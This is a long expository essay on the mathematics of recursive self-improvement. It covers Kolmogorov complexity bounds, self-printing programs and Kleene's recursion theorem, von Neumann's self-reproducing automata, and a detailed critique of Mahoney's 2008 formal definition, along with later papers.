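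A solver for long programs must therefore be complex, but making a program more complex doesn't necessarily make it a better solver. Yudkowsky pointed out that adding random bits also raises complexity. The right bits would help enormously, though. Suppose a solver contained the program that runs the longest among all the programs of up to N bits that halt. It could run that program, count the steps, and then run any other program of up to N bits for the same number of steps. If the other program hadn't halted by then, it never would. The solver would be only a constant longer than N bits, but nobody has a general way to find the longest-running program. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. A version of this construction shows that such a machine exists, although nobody could recognise it.

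The bound implies that a closed line with a seed of a million bits will never decide halting for all programs much longer than a million bits. Yudkowsky accepted limits of this kind. He agreed that a self-improving mind without senses should be unable to determine the longest run of any 100-state machine that halts, but he expected the same of a civilisation spread across a universe far larger than ours. A limit that would also apply to such a civilisation is little evidence about whether a program can surpass its programmers.

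He also doubted that sensory data would help with mathematics. If a mind would recognise a brilliant proof written in the sky, then with unlimited memory it could list every message the sky might contain, work out its reaction to each, and find the proof without looking up. This argument is sound if computation is unlimited. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 bits, so for any real program, searching for a proof is vastly harder than receiving one. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this difference because it puts no limit on running time.

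### Measures that computation can raise

Several measures do take time into account. The time-bounded complexity of a string, for a limit of t steps, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string within t steps. A long computation can greatly increase it. Suppose a search program runs every program of up to m bits for t steps each, then outputs the first string of m + 1 bits that none of them produced. Such a string must exist, because there are 2^(m+1) strings of m + 1 bits and only 2^(m+1) − 1 programs. Its time-bounded complexity is greater than m, but its ordinary complexity can be small, because the search program contains only a short loop and the numbers m and t. If m is a million, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits will output a string with a time-bounded complexity above a million, and it could store that string in its successor. The search takes roughly 2ᵐ ×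 t steps, so nobody could carry it out for such a large m.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures the running time itself. For an allowance of s bits, a string's depth is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that produces it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. Without the allowance, a program one bit too long would not count even if it ran a billion times faster. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is shallow too, because a program that simply contains the record is close to the shortest and prints it quickly. The table of best chess moves is probably deep, since nobody knows a short program that produces it without an enormous search. Bennett proved that a quick computation cannot turn a shallow string into a much deeper one, so depth is evidence that a long computation took place.

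Computing can therefore give a program something that its ordinary complexity does not measure. But neither measure indicates ability. The missing string in the search above is useless, even though it has high time-bounded complexity and takes a huge amount of computation to find.

Improvements in speed are easier to recognise. Denis (2008) proposed in *A model of RSI* that a problem-solver improves itself when it finds a way to do the same work with less time and memory. Such an improvement need not change the problem-solver's complexity. Mahoney asked on the AGI mailing list, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. If so, computing power can substitute for some of the information in a program's text, and the bound on complexity does not limit how much computing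 power the program uses.

Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without records of human games. The rules and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, yet training produced large neural networks that play better than any person. Increasing the number of training games from one to 10²⁰ would add only a few characters to the description, so the trained network contains almost nothing new by Kolmogorov's measure. But someone who wants to play Go today would much rather have the trained network than the training program.

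To measure what such a computation adds, they consider an observer with limited time who wants to describe some data briefly. The observer chooses a program that runs within the limit and assigns probabilities to the possible data, then uses further bits to specify which data occurred. For the program that makes the expected total length as short as possible, they call the program's length the "epiplexity" of the data and the expected number of further bits the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is supposed to capture structure, while time-bounded entropy is supposed to capture what looks random to this observer.

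A secure pseudorandom generator could stretch 256 random bits into a million, although nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time would find almost a million bits of entropy in the output and almost no epiplexity. The generator creates a lot of apparent information, but almost none of it is structure the observer can learn. The output's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is only a little over 256 bits, because the shortest program can contain the original random bits and run the generator quickly.

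Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which they call a very modest amount. Their case that computation can create much more structure relies on experiments with neural networks. Epiplexity also applies to data rather than to successor programs, and a learner may extract a lot of structure that is useless for the task at hand.

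### The objection after 2008

In 2023 a Twitter user called @atroyn argued again that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. @atroyn defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly, and reasoned that a more intelligent program must be more complex because it captures more of the world's complexity. To improve itself, a program p₁ would therefore have to output a more complex program p₂, which @atroyn took to be impossible.

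A reply of the same year, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, rejects the assumption that better predictors are more complex. A short program can express an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which needs only an initial assignment of probabilities, such as Solomonoff's, and a rule for updating it. A bad reasoner can be far more complex, because its description has to include its exact mistakes. One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them, while the other calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola gives better predictions and takes less information to specify.

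@atroyn had tried to defend the assumption by saying that if a simpler program predicted as well as p₁, then p₁'s complexity would not be the minimum for that level of intelligence. The same commenter found the mistake. The complexity of p₁ is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly like p₁, and a program that behaves differently may predict just as well and be much shorter.

Another commenter suggested that @atroyn meant p₁ to be the shortest of all programs that reach its level of accuracy. In that case a better predictor can't be simpler than p₁, since it would reach that level too. The bound then matters, because a closed line starting from p₁ can gain only about log n bits in n generations. But a further reply pointed out that a first program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level. Such a program has room to become faster, and to become more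 accurate without becoming more complex.

The reply accepts that a successor's complexity is at most that of its predecessor, which de Blanc had disproved fifteen years earlier. A commenter gave the correct version, that a successor's complexity can exceed its predecessor's by at most a constant. The commenter also cited a result that supports @atroyn. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a program that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be highly complex itself. Like the theorem about halting, Legg's result concerns success on every case up to some level, and a program can improve a great deal without achieving that.

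Two papers from 2026 use the same mathematics. In the first, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues consider a system with a fixed starting state and a fixed rule for changing state. They show that the complexity of its history after n steps is at most about 2 log₂ n, plus a constant. This bound is higher than log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, but the reasoning is the same, because the starting state, the rule and the number of steps determine the whole history. They conclude that a fixed architecture cannot generate irreducible new information, and that unbounded intelligence needs a memory outside the individual system.

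They also say that physical systems are fixed in this sense and that connecting finitely many agents does not remove the bound. If so, the bound also applies to the scientific community, unless physics supplies true randomness. Yet scientists have learned a great deal. The bound can't be used to tell a system that keeps discovering things from one that has stopped. Adding an external memory does not remove the bound either, because a memory that receives nothing from outside is part of a larger fixed system.

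*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies related theorems to language models that train on their own output. One is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. This is a good reason to doubt that a model can learn new facts about the world from its own output, but it doesn't prevent the model from finding a faster algorithm or a proof. The paper therefore allows for self-improvement if the system proposes changes and evaluates them by some criterion other than how well they reproduce its current output.

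## How a program can contain and copy its own description

A program that rewrites itself needs its own text, and some writers have doubted that it can have the complete text. Yampolskiy argued that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for the results. If it stores the results in extra memory, that memory becomes part of the system and the model must cover it too. The system would then need a model of its model, and so on without end. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same difficulty for a program that prints its own text. A complete copy of the program does not fit inside it, and trying to put one there makes the program infinitely long.

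A program can produce a copy of its own text without containing a literal copy. No finite text can contain itself as a proper part, because the part would be shorter than the whole.

### A program that prints itself

In the pseudo-code below, + joins two pieces of text, quote(T) puts double quotation marks around T, and newline is a line break.

```
T = "print('T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T)"
print('T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T)
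```

The first line stores a text under the name T. The second line prints "T = ", the stored text in quotation marks, a line break, and the stored text again without quotation marks. The output matches the program character for character.

The program's first line stores the text T in quotation marks as data, and its second line is the same text without quotation marks, which runs as an instruction. T describes only the second line. The program can rebuild the first line by putting T in quotation marks, so it avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions.

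*A machine that prints its own description* does the same with Turing machines. Let B be a machine that reads some text w on its tape, works out the description of a machine that prints w, and writes that description followed by w. Let A be a machine that prints B's description. When A runs and then B, A leaves B's description on the tape and B adds A's description in front of it, so the tape holds the description of the combined machine. A contains B's description, but B works out A's description from the tape instead of containing it.

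The computer scientist John Case illustrates the idea in *Machine Self-Reference* with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board. The robot reads its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, there is no infinite regress. Writing on the board doesn't change the program being copied, so this holds even if the board counts as part of the system, as Yampolskiy would argue. His objection applies only to a system that tries to record its full state, including the record.

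### Von Neumann's automata

Von Neumann used the same division in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build another like itself from loose parts. In his design, a constructor A builds any machine X from its description, desc(X), and a copier B duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller C has B copy the description, has A build X from one copy, and attaches the other copy to X. Given desc(A + B + C), the machine builds a second A + B + C with its own description attached. Because A, B and C work for any X, a designer can finish them before writing their description, so the design isn't circular. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, says that using the description in both ways avoids the regress. Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998) compares this to the way cells both interpret and copy their genes, which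 biologists worked out in the decade after von Neumann's design.

The design also allows a machine to build offspring with more parts than it has. If A + B + C receives desc(A + B + C + D), where D is any other machine, it builds A + B + C + D, which then passes D on to its offspring. Offspring inherit random changes to the description of D, but a change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves them unable to reproduce. Von Neumann guessed, but did not prove, that the threshold below which machines can only build simpler ones was in the millions of parts.

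Later work showed that a machine that only copies itself can be very small. Von Neumann's detailed design, a pattern on a grid whose squares each have 29 possible states, needed somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 squares. According to Sipper, Christopher Langton made a loop of 86 squares in 1984 that copies itself but cannot build anything else, and James Reggia and colleagues later needed only five squares. These counts depend on how much of the copying is built into the grid's rules, and von Neumann himself had warned that giving the parts too many abilities would make the problem trivial. A machine must be larger if it also builds whatever a description specifies. Even such a machine has no way of finding a useful D. Von Neumann left that to mutation and selection, so his threshold concerns the ability to pass improvements on.

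### The recursion theorem

Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends the trick from printing to any use of a program's own text. Write run(e, x) for the output of program e on input x, which the usual notation gives as φₑ(x). Let ψ(z, x) be any partial function that a program can compute from a text z and an input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

run(e, x) = ψ(e, x).

A programmer can therefore write a program as if it received its own text as an extra input z, and the theorem supplies an equivalent program that doesn't need the extra input. Choosing ψ(z, x) = z gives a program that prints its own text.

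The proof uses the s-m-n theorem, by which one program can build a value into another. Let s(u, v) be the text of program u with v built in as its first input, so that run(s(u, v), x) = run(u, v, x). Let d be a program that takes u and x, computes s(u, u), and outputs ψ(s(u, u), x). Finally, let e = s(d, d), which is d with its own text built in. Then

run(e, x) = run(d, d, x) = ψ(s(d, d), x) = ψ(e, x).

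The text d is used twice, as the program that runs and as the data built into it, just like T in the pseudo-code.

Many textbooks state the theorem in another form. For every computable f that turns any text into another text, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). This follows if we choose ψ(z, x) = run(f(z), x). This e behaves like f(e) but does not necessarily output it. To get a program e that outputs f(e), we choose ψ(z, x) = f(z) instead.

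### A line of programs

To get a sequence of programs in which each outputs the next, we add a parameter n. The theorem also holds for programs with more than one input, so there is a program e that takes n and x, ignores x, and outputs its own text with n + 1 built in:

run(e, n, x) = s(e, n + 1).

Let g(n) = s(e, n). Then run(g(n), x) = run(e, n, x) = s(e, n + 1) = g(n + 1). So g(1) outputs g(2), which outputs g(3), and so on. In pseudo-code, where digits(n) writes a number as text, g(1) is:

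```
n = 1
T = "print('n = ' + digits(n + 1) + newline + 'T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T)"
print('n = ' + digits(n + 1) + newline + 'T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T)
```

This prints the same three lines with n = 2 at the top. It is an exact version of de Blanc's machine with the rising model number. Each program in the sequence has a different first line, so there are infinitely many different texts, as his counting argument about complexity requires.

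The parameter can be the text q of a chess program instead of a number, and each generation can apply some procedure h that alters chess programs instead of adding 1. The line then contains q, h(q), h(h(q)) and so on, if h always finishes. The parameter can also include the text of h, in which case each generation can change the procedure that will alter the next one. The recursion theorem therefore supplies the copying for any computable method of self-rewriting, including methods that make the program worse every time, so any improvement has to come from h.

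### What counts as a copy

In the thread Mahoney started, de Blanc put the model number "somewhere in its memory". Whether the child is a copy or a new machine depends on what we compare.

Suppose the program text is fixed and the model number is stored in a separate memory. If we compare only the texts, every child is an exact copy, so the line contains just one program, and the counting argument fails because it needs infinitely many programs. If we compare text and memory together, every child is new and the argument works. Putting the number in the text, as g does, removes the ambiguity.

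Comparing behaviour gives another answer. The programs g(1) and g(2) behave differently, because one outputs g(2) and the other g(3). But suppose each generation also contains the same chess program and outputs its successor only when someone types a special command. The generations then differ in text but play identical chess, so anyone interested only in chess would call them copies. Conversely, two computers may run the same universal program with different data in memory, so that one plays chess while the other does accounts.

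Yampolskiy raised a related problem about the word "self". If a program replaces most of its source code in each generation, it is unclear what has improved itself. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", because he saw the program as trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better. This fits the formal model, in which a successor is just an output and need not be the same system as its parent.

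### Offspring that can do more than their parents

The logician John Myhill's *The abstract theory of self-reproduction* (1964) presents a theory of machines that produce offspring more capable than themselves. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives one way to build a line of such machines. The first machine lists everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic. On request, each machine outputs a successor that has all of its axioms plus one stating that the parent's axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the original axioms are true, so is every axiom added later, and each successor proves everything its parent proves and at least one theorem that its parent cannot.

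This line of machines improves forever by an exact measure, with no outside input and hardly any gain in Kolmogorov complexity. But the improvement is narrow, because the machines gain consistency statements, which few people need. A parent also can't prove the axiom it passes on, and a programmer could have written a single program at the start that lists the theorems of every machine in the line.

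Mahoney claimed that a program able to produce a better one must already be as good, and Yampolskiy offered an informal proof. If a program modifies itself and then solves a problem, the modification was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve it all along. By this reasoning, machine 1 can already prove everything its descendants prove. One may use "can" this way, but then every ancestor gets credit for all that its descendants do. Descendants then cannot surpass their ancestors by definition, but there is still no limit on what they can achieve.

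Case, partly inspired by Myhill, studied machines that build distorted versions of themselves. He used the recursion theorem in *A note on degrees of self-describing Turing machines* (1971) and studied successive generations of machines in *Periodicity in generations of automata* (1974). Some lines of descent end with a sterile machine, some begin repeating every n generations after a delay, and some never repeat. Sipper reports that Case showed that no algorithm can determine many of these facts from the first machine. Even if we know that no descendant is sterile, no general method can decide whether the line will eventually repeat.

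The program g shows why. Given any program p, we can change generation n so that it first runs p for n steps. It then outputs an exact copy of itself if p has halted, and generation n + 1 as before if not. The line starts repeating if p halts and never repeats if p runs forever, so a procedure that could tell whether any such line ever starts repeating would solve the halting problem. The designer of a self-rewriting program may therefore know its complete text and still be unable to tell whether its descendants will ever stop changing.

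### Having the code and predicting the behaviour

The program itself faces the same limit. A program might obtain its own text, run it, add 1 to the result and print the sum. If it printed 7, the copy it ran would also have printed 7, and the program would have printed 8. So it never prints anything, but runs a copy, which runs another copy, and so on forever. This infinite regress arises because the program simulates itself, not because it contains its own description.

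More generally, no program that halts can simulate every step of its current run. The simulation alone would take at least as many steps as the whole run, leaving none for the program to obtain its own text. But a program can easily run itself on other inputs. For example, a program that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to 5 may call itself to multiply those from 1 to 4. A program can also simulate the first thousand steps of its own run and then do something else.

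We can sometimes predict what a program will do without running it. We worked out what the self-printing program prints by reading it, and a program could contain the same reasoning about itself. But no method works for all programs, and having its own text gives a program no advantage over an outsider who has the same text. A program can even use its text to do the opposite of what a given predictor predicts.

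The self-printing program reproduces T without analysing what T does, so Case calls this kind of self-knowledge "low level". Yampolskiy noted that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggested that a system may lose the ability to analyse itself as it grows more complex. The recursion theorem doesn't answer this concern, because what a program gains from having its own text depends on what else it can do with that text. Case cites a result by his student James Royer about control structures, which are ways of combining programs into new ones. Self-reference and if-then-else are together enough to build every control structure, though neither can be built from the other alone.

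### The proposed introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and use the results to choose modifications. They call the level at which a system acquires this ability the introspection threshold, by analogy with von Neumann.

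The paper's model is a program that obtains its own text, simulates it for at most T steps, scores the record of the simulation with an evaluator V, and gives the score and the text to a modifier M, which outputs a successor. If V and M always halt, the recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The main text uses the textbook form of the theorem, which yields a program that behaves like its successor. The model requires the form that yields a program that outputs its successor, but this mistake is easy to fix.

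Their completeness theorem is harder to repair. It states that any program of this kind can reach every possible text through a finite series of self-modifications. But by their definition, the V and M stored in a program determine its successor, so a program whose M leaves the text unchanged will output itself forever. The theorem as stated is therefore false. Their proof chooses new modifiers along the way, including one that outputs the desired text, so it shows only that for every text, some program of this kind outputs it.

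Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a safety rule in a program's text is secure only if something outside the program enforces it. But if M only raises a model number, every generation will keep the rule. The theorem therefore doesn't make outside enforcement logically necessary, though such enforcement may still be wise because people may not know what M will do.

Another of their theorems concerns systems that can make any chosen edit to any part of themselves. They argue that such a system must store a description of itself and have a way to decode it, unless something outside supplies its text. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Case's robot, which has a mirror, or an ordinary program that opens its own source file. It also doesn't cover programs that can rewrite only some of their parts, though these may improve for a long time. A further theorem applies Rice's theorem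 to prove that no procedure can decide in general whether a successor performs well enough. The remaining two relate a version of the model to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

None of this establishes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues first claim informally that systems below a critical level of self-modelling degrade and those at or above it keep improving. They then conjecture, more narrowly, that only a system with the introspective design can keep modifying itself. If introspection includes simulating and evaluating oneself, the counter program refutes the conjecture, because it does neither and still modifies itself forever. The line of theorem-proving machines also does neither, and it even improves forever. If introspection requires only a stored description and a way to decode it, the two-line program that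 prints itself already has it, so the threshold is very low.

They also review experiments on large language models and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. One obstacle they name is that a model has far more weights (the numbers set in training) than it can read as text at once. But a program can copy or alter a file without reading it all at once, and they grant that a self-description need not list every weight. Their evidence that self-improvement soon levels off comes mainly from studies published between 2023 and 2025. They mention other possible causes of the leveling off, such as the lack of reliable outside feedback and the damage from training on a model's own output. They have no scale for locating the threshold and leave open whether it is sharp or gradual.

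## Mahoney's definition of a self-improving program

On 14 September 2008, three months after asking SL4 for a model, Mahoney announced that he had written a "rather trivial" recursively self-improving program and a draft paper defining the term. By 2010 the paper at the same web address was titled *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*. Yampolskiy reprinted its definitions in his 2015 survey. The definitions use only programs, numbers and running times, so they avoid the undefined "capability" of the growth equations.

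### Goals

Mahoney defines a goal as a function G that assigns a real number to each natural number. The natural numbers are the possible outputs of programs, and G(x) is the score of output x. Every program runs on the same fixed universal machine and receives a single input t, which is also its time limit. P(t) is the output of program P on input t if P halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

P has goal G at time t if two conditions hold:

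- G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every t′ > t;
- G(P(t′)) > G(P(t)) for at least one t′ > t.

In words, more time never lowers the score, and enough extra time raises it. Yampolskiy adds that if P has goal G, then P's score never falls and never reaches a maximum once t is above some constant C. So "P has goal G", with no time mentioned, presumably means that P has the goal at every t above some C.

A goal of this kind describes what a program does, regardless of what its programmer intended. The program that outputs t has both G(x) = x and G(x) = x² as goals. A program that always outputs 7 has no goal.

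The ban on a maximum excludes some goals that people would expect the definition to cover. Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, restates part of Mahoney's definition and gives as examples of self-improving programs one that gets better at chess by playing against itself and one that looks for large prime numbers within t steps. The prime search fits the definition. Let G(x) be x if x is prime and 0 otherwise. There is no largest prime, so a program can go on finding larger ones as t increases. For chess, let x encode complete instructions for choosing moves, and let G(x) be the results these instructions achieve against a fixed set of opponents. The rules allow only finitely many different games, so there are only finitely many ways to play and finitely many possible scores. A score that never falls must therefore eventually stop rising. The definition rules out this goal, and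 even a program that played perfectly would fail it because it could not improve. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, makes a similar point about checkers, which researchers have solved completely.

### Improvement and succession

Mahoney next defines when a program Q improves on a program P. Yampolskiy prints three conditions: P and Q both have the goal; there is a t at which G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)); and there are no t and t′ > t for which G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)). The last condition contradicts the one before it, so as printed no program could improve on any other. It also mentions t′ without using it, which suggests a copying error. The smallest repair is that Q leads at some t and P never leads after that:

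G(Q(t)) > G(P(t)) for some t, and G(Q(t′)) ≥ G(P(t′)) for every t′ > t.

This condition is a reconstruction, and Mahoney's own may have been different. The reconstructed condition behaves as an improvement relation should. Two programs cannot improve on each other, because the one that took the lead later would violate the condition for the one that led earlier. If R improves on Q and Q improves on P, then R improves on P.

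An improving sequence is an infinite sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program improves on the one before. Mahoney also allows the input −1, on which a program outputs the text of another program. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program with respect to G if the sequence is improving and Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i.

### A program that meets the definition

Let G(x) = x, so that larger outputs are better, and let Pₙ output t + n. The counter program from the section on self-copying needs only one change, which is to print its successor on input −1 and t + n on any other input. P₁ is:

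```
n = 1
T = "if t = -1 then print('n = ' + digits(n + 1) + newline + 'T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T) else print(digits(t + n))"
if t = -1 then print('n = ' + digits(n + 1) + newline + 'T = ' + quote(T) + newline + T) else print(digits(t + n))
```

P₂ has n = 2 in the first line, and so on. Without the time limit, each program would output one more than its parent at every t. With the limit, this can fail for small t, because a program with a larger n has more digits to process. Suppose Pₙ takes 10 steps for each binary digit of t and another 10 for each binary digit of n. On input 85, which has seven binary digits, P₁ needs 80 steps and finishes, while P₂ needs 90 and doesn't.

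| t | P₁(t) | P₂(t) | P₁₀₀₀(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 91 | 92 | 0 |
| 180 | 181 | 182 | 1,180 |

P₁ leads P₂ from t = 80 to t = 89, and P₂ leads from t = 90 onwards. P₂ would therefore fail a definition that required a successor to do at least as well at every t. It meets the reconstructed condition because it stays ahead from t = 90.

The constant C lets a program have the goal even if more time lowers its score at some small values of t. P₂₀ needs 120 steps when t has seven binary digits, so it finishes for t = 120 to 127. At t = 128 the input grows to eight digits and the program needs 130 steps, so it outputs 0 at t = 128 and 129 and finishes again from t = 130 onward. P₂₀ still has the goal because more time never lowers its score above t = 129.

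With these figures, P₁ is a recursively self-improving program, but at t = 180 the best program in the sequence is P₁₀₂₃, which outputs 1,203. P₁₀₂₄ runs out of time because its number has one more digit, so it outputs 0, as does every later program. Other sequences can do better at t = 180, but none can keep improving forever at that limit, because a machine can produce only finitely many different outputs in 180 steps. Endless improvement in Mahoney's sense always requires time limits that grow without end.

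### One ordinary program beats the whole sequence

A program that outputs t² and does nothing to improve itself overtakes Pₙ when t² > t + n, that is, when t(t − 1) > n. If squaring a number of d digits takes 10d² steps, the program finishes in time at every t from 1,210 onwards. At t = 1,210 it outputs 1,464,100, while P₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ outputs 1,001,210. It overtakes Pₙ later when n is larger, but it always does. By Mahoney's definition, this one program improves on every member of the infinite sequence.

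Larger steps between generations don't help. If each program doubles n instead of adding 1, the outputs are t + 1, t + 2, t + 4, t + 8 and so on. Every program in this sequence still outputs t plus a constant, and t² eventually exceeds that whatever the constant is, even though each improvement is twice the size of the last and the sequence looks much more like an intelligence explosion. t² is itself far from the limit, since a program that writes a one followed by √t zeros eventually exceeds it by an enormous margin.

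The squaring program can take a very long time to overtake a descendant for good. After a thousand doublings, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 1,001 binary digits. If each digit again takes 10 steps, this thousandth descendant outputs 0 at every limit below 10,150 steps, and the squaring program is ahead from t = 1,210 until then. The descendant then gives the larger output until t is slightly above 2⁵⁰⁰, which is far more steps than any computer could carry out. The comparison with t² is fair only because Mahoney's definition also ranks programs by what happens eventually. It shows that infinitely many improvements can all stay below a level that a programmer could exceed with one line of code.

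The definition also does not measure the size of an improvement. It depends only on which of two scores is higher, so any change to G that preserves the order of the scores does not change which programs count as self-improving. If G(x) = x/(x + 1) replaces G(x) = x, the scores for outputs 1, 2, 3 become 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and no score reaches 1. P₁ is still recursively self-improving, although the total gain across all its descendants is less than one point. Using only the order of scores avoids the problem of choosing a scale, which made "exponential self-improvement" meaningless in the growth equations, but it also means that the definition does not distinguish an explosion from a process that has almost stopped.

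### Denis's objection

Denis replied on 15 September that a program which searches for better behaviour without using other data could be a good idea, but that this was very different from a program "rewriting itself", which he called ill-defined. A running universal machine can write over the cells that hold its program as well as on empty cells of its tape. If the program occupies C cells, the only advantage of overwriting it is that the computation has C more cells to use. For a program of 1,000 cells that needs a million cells of working space, this saves 0.1%, and the saving becomes negligible as the computation grows.

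His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the pile from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short recursive program solves it. To move three discs from peg A to peg C, it moves the top two to B, moves the largest to C, and then moves the two from B to C. To move two discs, it applies the same rule again. While it runs, the computer keeps a list of unfinished tasks, called the stack. Written out in full, the list might change like this:

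1. Move three discs from A to C.
2. Move two discs from A to B; move the largest from A to C; move two discs from B to C.
3. Move the smallest from A to C; move the middle one from A to B; move the smallest from C to B; move the largest from A to C; move two discs from B to C.

The recursive program that produces this list never changes. Anyone who mistakes the list for the program is, as Denis put it, "watching the wrong program" and will see a program that keeps rewriting itself into more detailed instructions.

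The same is true of the sequence t + n. We can describe it as infinitely many programs, each of which writes the next, or as one fixed program with an increasing number n. Denis's argument about overwritten cells is a weaker objection to the definition, since Mahoney's programs output their successors and need not overwrite anything. The argument also doesn't show that improvements are small, because a program that discovers a much faster method may gain far more than a constant. But the gain comes from the method, which an unchanged program could store as data and follow.

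### Mahoney's concession

Mahoney agreed the next day that code and data cannot be distinguished. He wrote that under his definitions, recursive self-improvement was no different from "a simple program with a goal", meaning one whose output would become more useful if it had more time.

Taken literally, this concession is slightly too broad, because the squaring program has a goal but doesn't output a successor on input −1. But successors are easy to add. Given any program P with a goal G, let Pₙ count the binary digits of t, add n, and run P with the result as both its input and its time limit. If t is 1,000, which has ten binary digits, P₅ runs P for at most 15 steps on input 15. On input −1, Pₙ outputs Pₙ₊₁, which the recursion theorem makes possible. For large t, Pₙ has plenty of time to do this, since even a limit of a million steps has only 20 binary digits.

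Each program in this sequence gives P one more step than its parent did. Above some t, the extra step never lowers the score, and at some larger t it raises the score, because P has goal G. So P₁ is recursively self-improving by the definition. The original P, which uses all t steps, improves on every program in the sequence. A recursively self-improving program for G therefore exists exactly when an ordinary program with goal G exists, and an apparent series of better programs may be a single program given more running time at each stage.

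Mahoney then asked how to define recursive self-improvement meaningfully. His possible examples were accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge, books on how to write books, software that helps people write software or design faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger human brains. He did not want to include machine learning or economic development. Besides excluding outside information, he now required that the agents making the improvements know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are making progress. In his counterexamples, the agents and the larger system have different goals. For example, a teacher's goals differ from a student's, and evolution favours competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

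This comes closer to his demand in June that the agents work out their improvements themselves. None of the programs in the sequence t + n does that. Each adds 1 because it is written to do so, and only whoever wrote P₁ knows why 1 is better than −1. Mahoney ended his message by asking how to express the idea formally as a property of Turing machines. The definitions that Yampolskiy reprinted from the 2010 version omit the new requirement.

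In October, Denis followed with his own proposal, to count savings of time and memory as self-improvement. It concerned a general problem-solver that finds the shortest program for a problem, converts it into one that runs within the available resources, and runs the result. Denis saw that such a solver was useless in full generality, because finding the shortest program is uncomputable and, he thought, no computer could apply the solver to itself. He suggested restricting it to a "context", the much smaller set of problems that actually occur. The restriction is sensible, but the difficulty then lies in describing the context, which he did not do.

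### What the definition leaves open

Mahoney's definition does not require G to be computable. There are more functions from natural numbers to real numbers than there are programs, so most possible goals are not computable, but a program can still have one. For example, suppose all programs are listed in order and G(x) is the number of programs among the first x that halt on input 0. G goes up by one at x exactly when program x halts, so a program that computed G for every x would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But G never falls as x increases and has no maximum, so the sequence t + n is an improving sequence for this goal too, even though its programs cannot in general calculate their own scores. Even when G is computable, in the sense that a program can work out each score to any number of decimal places, no procedure can always tell whether two scores are equal.

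The model includes no check that a successor is better. The condition covers every later t, so running two programs up to some limit cannot settle it. At every limit up to 1,000 steps, the squaring program is level with or behind P₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, so a tester who stopped there would prefer the wrong program. A programmer can still prove from the formula t + n that each program in the sequence improves on the last, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no method can certify improvements for all programs.

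The model of programs with a built-in evaluator and modifier has a similar gap. A modifier that improves the original program S₀ may do nothing for its successor S₁ or make it worse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* nevertheless treats the rest of the improving sequence as automatic once a designer has chosen an evaluator and modifier that make S₁ better than S₀. Mahoney's stricter definition requires every successor to improve on its parent, but it provides no way to find out whether this happens.

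The definition limits only the number of steps a program takes on input t. It sets no separate limit on memory or program length, and no limit on the time a program takes to write its successor, since an input of −1 cannot serve as a number of steps. P₁ could spend a trillion years searching for P₂ and still count as recursively self-improving. The definition also doesn't require any program to be better than its parent at producing successors, because G scores only the outputs on ordinary inputs, not the output on −1. Yampolskiy's strict sense of the term does require this.

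*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates three properties that Mahoney's single condition combines. One is autonomy, which means that the agent itself chooses lasting changes to the mechanism that governs its later revisions. The sequence t + n lacks it because the instruction for producing the next program never changes. Another is practical effectiveness, which means better performance or lower resource use when predecessor and successor have the same starting position, available resources and assessment. P₂ passes such a test against P₁ at t = 90 but fails it at t = 85, so the result depends on a budget that the definition does not specify.

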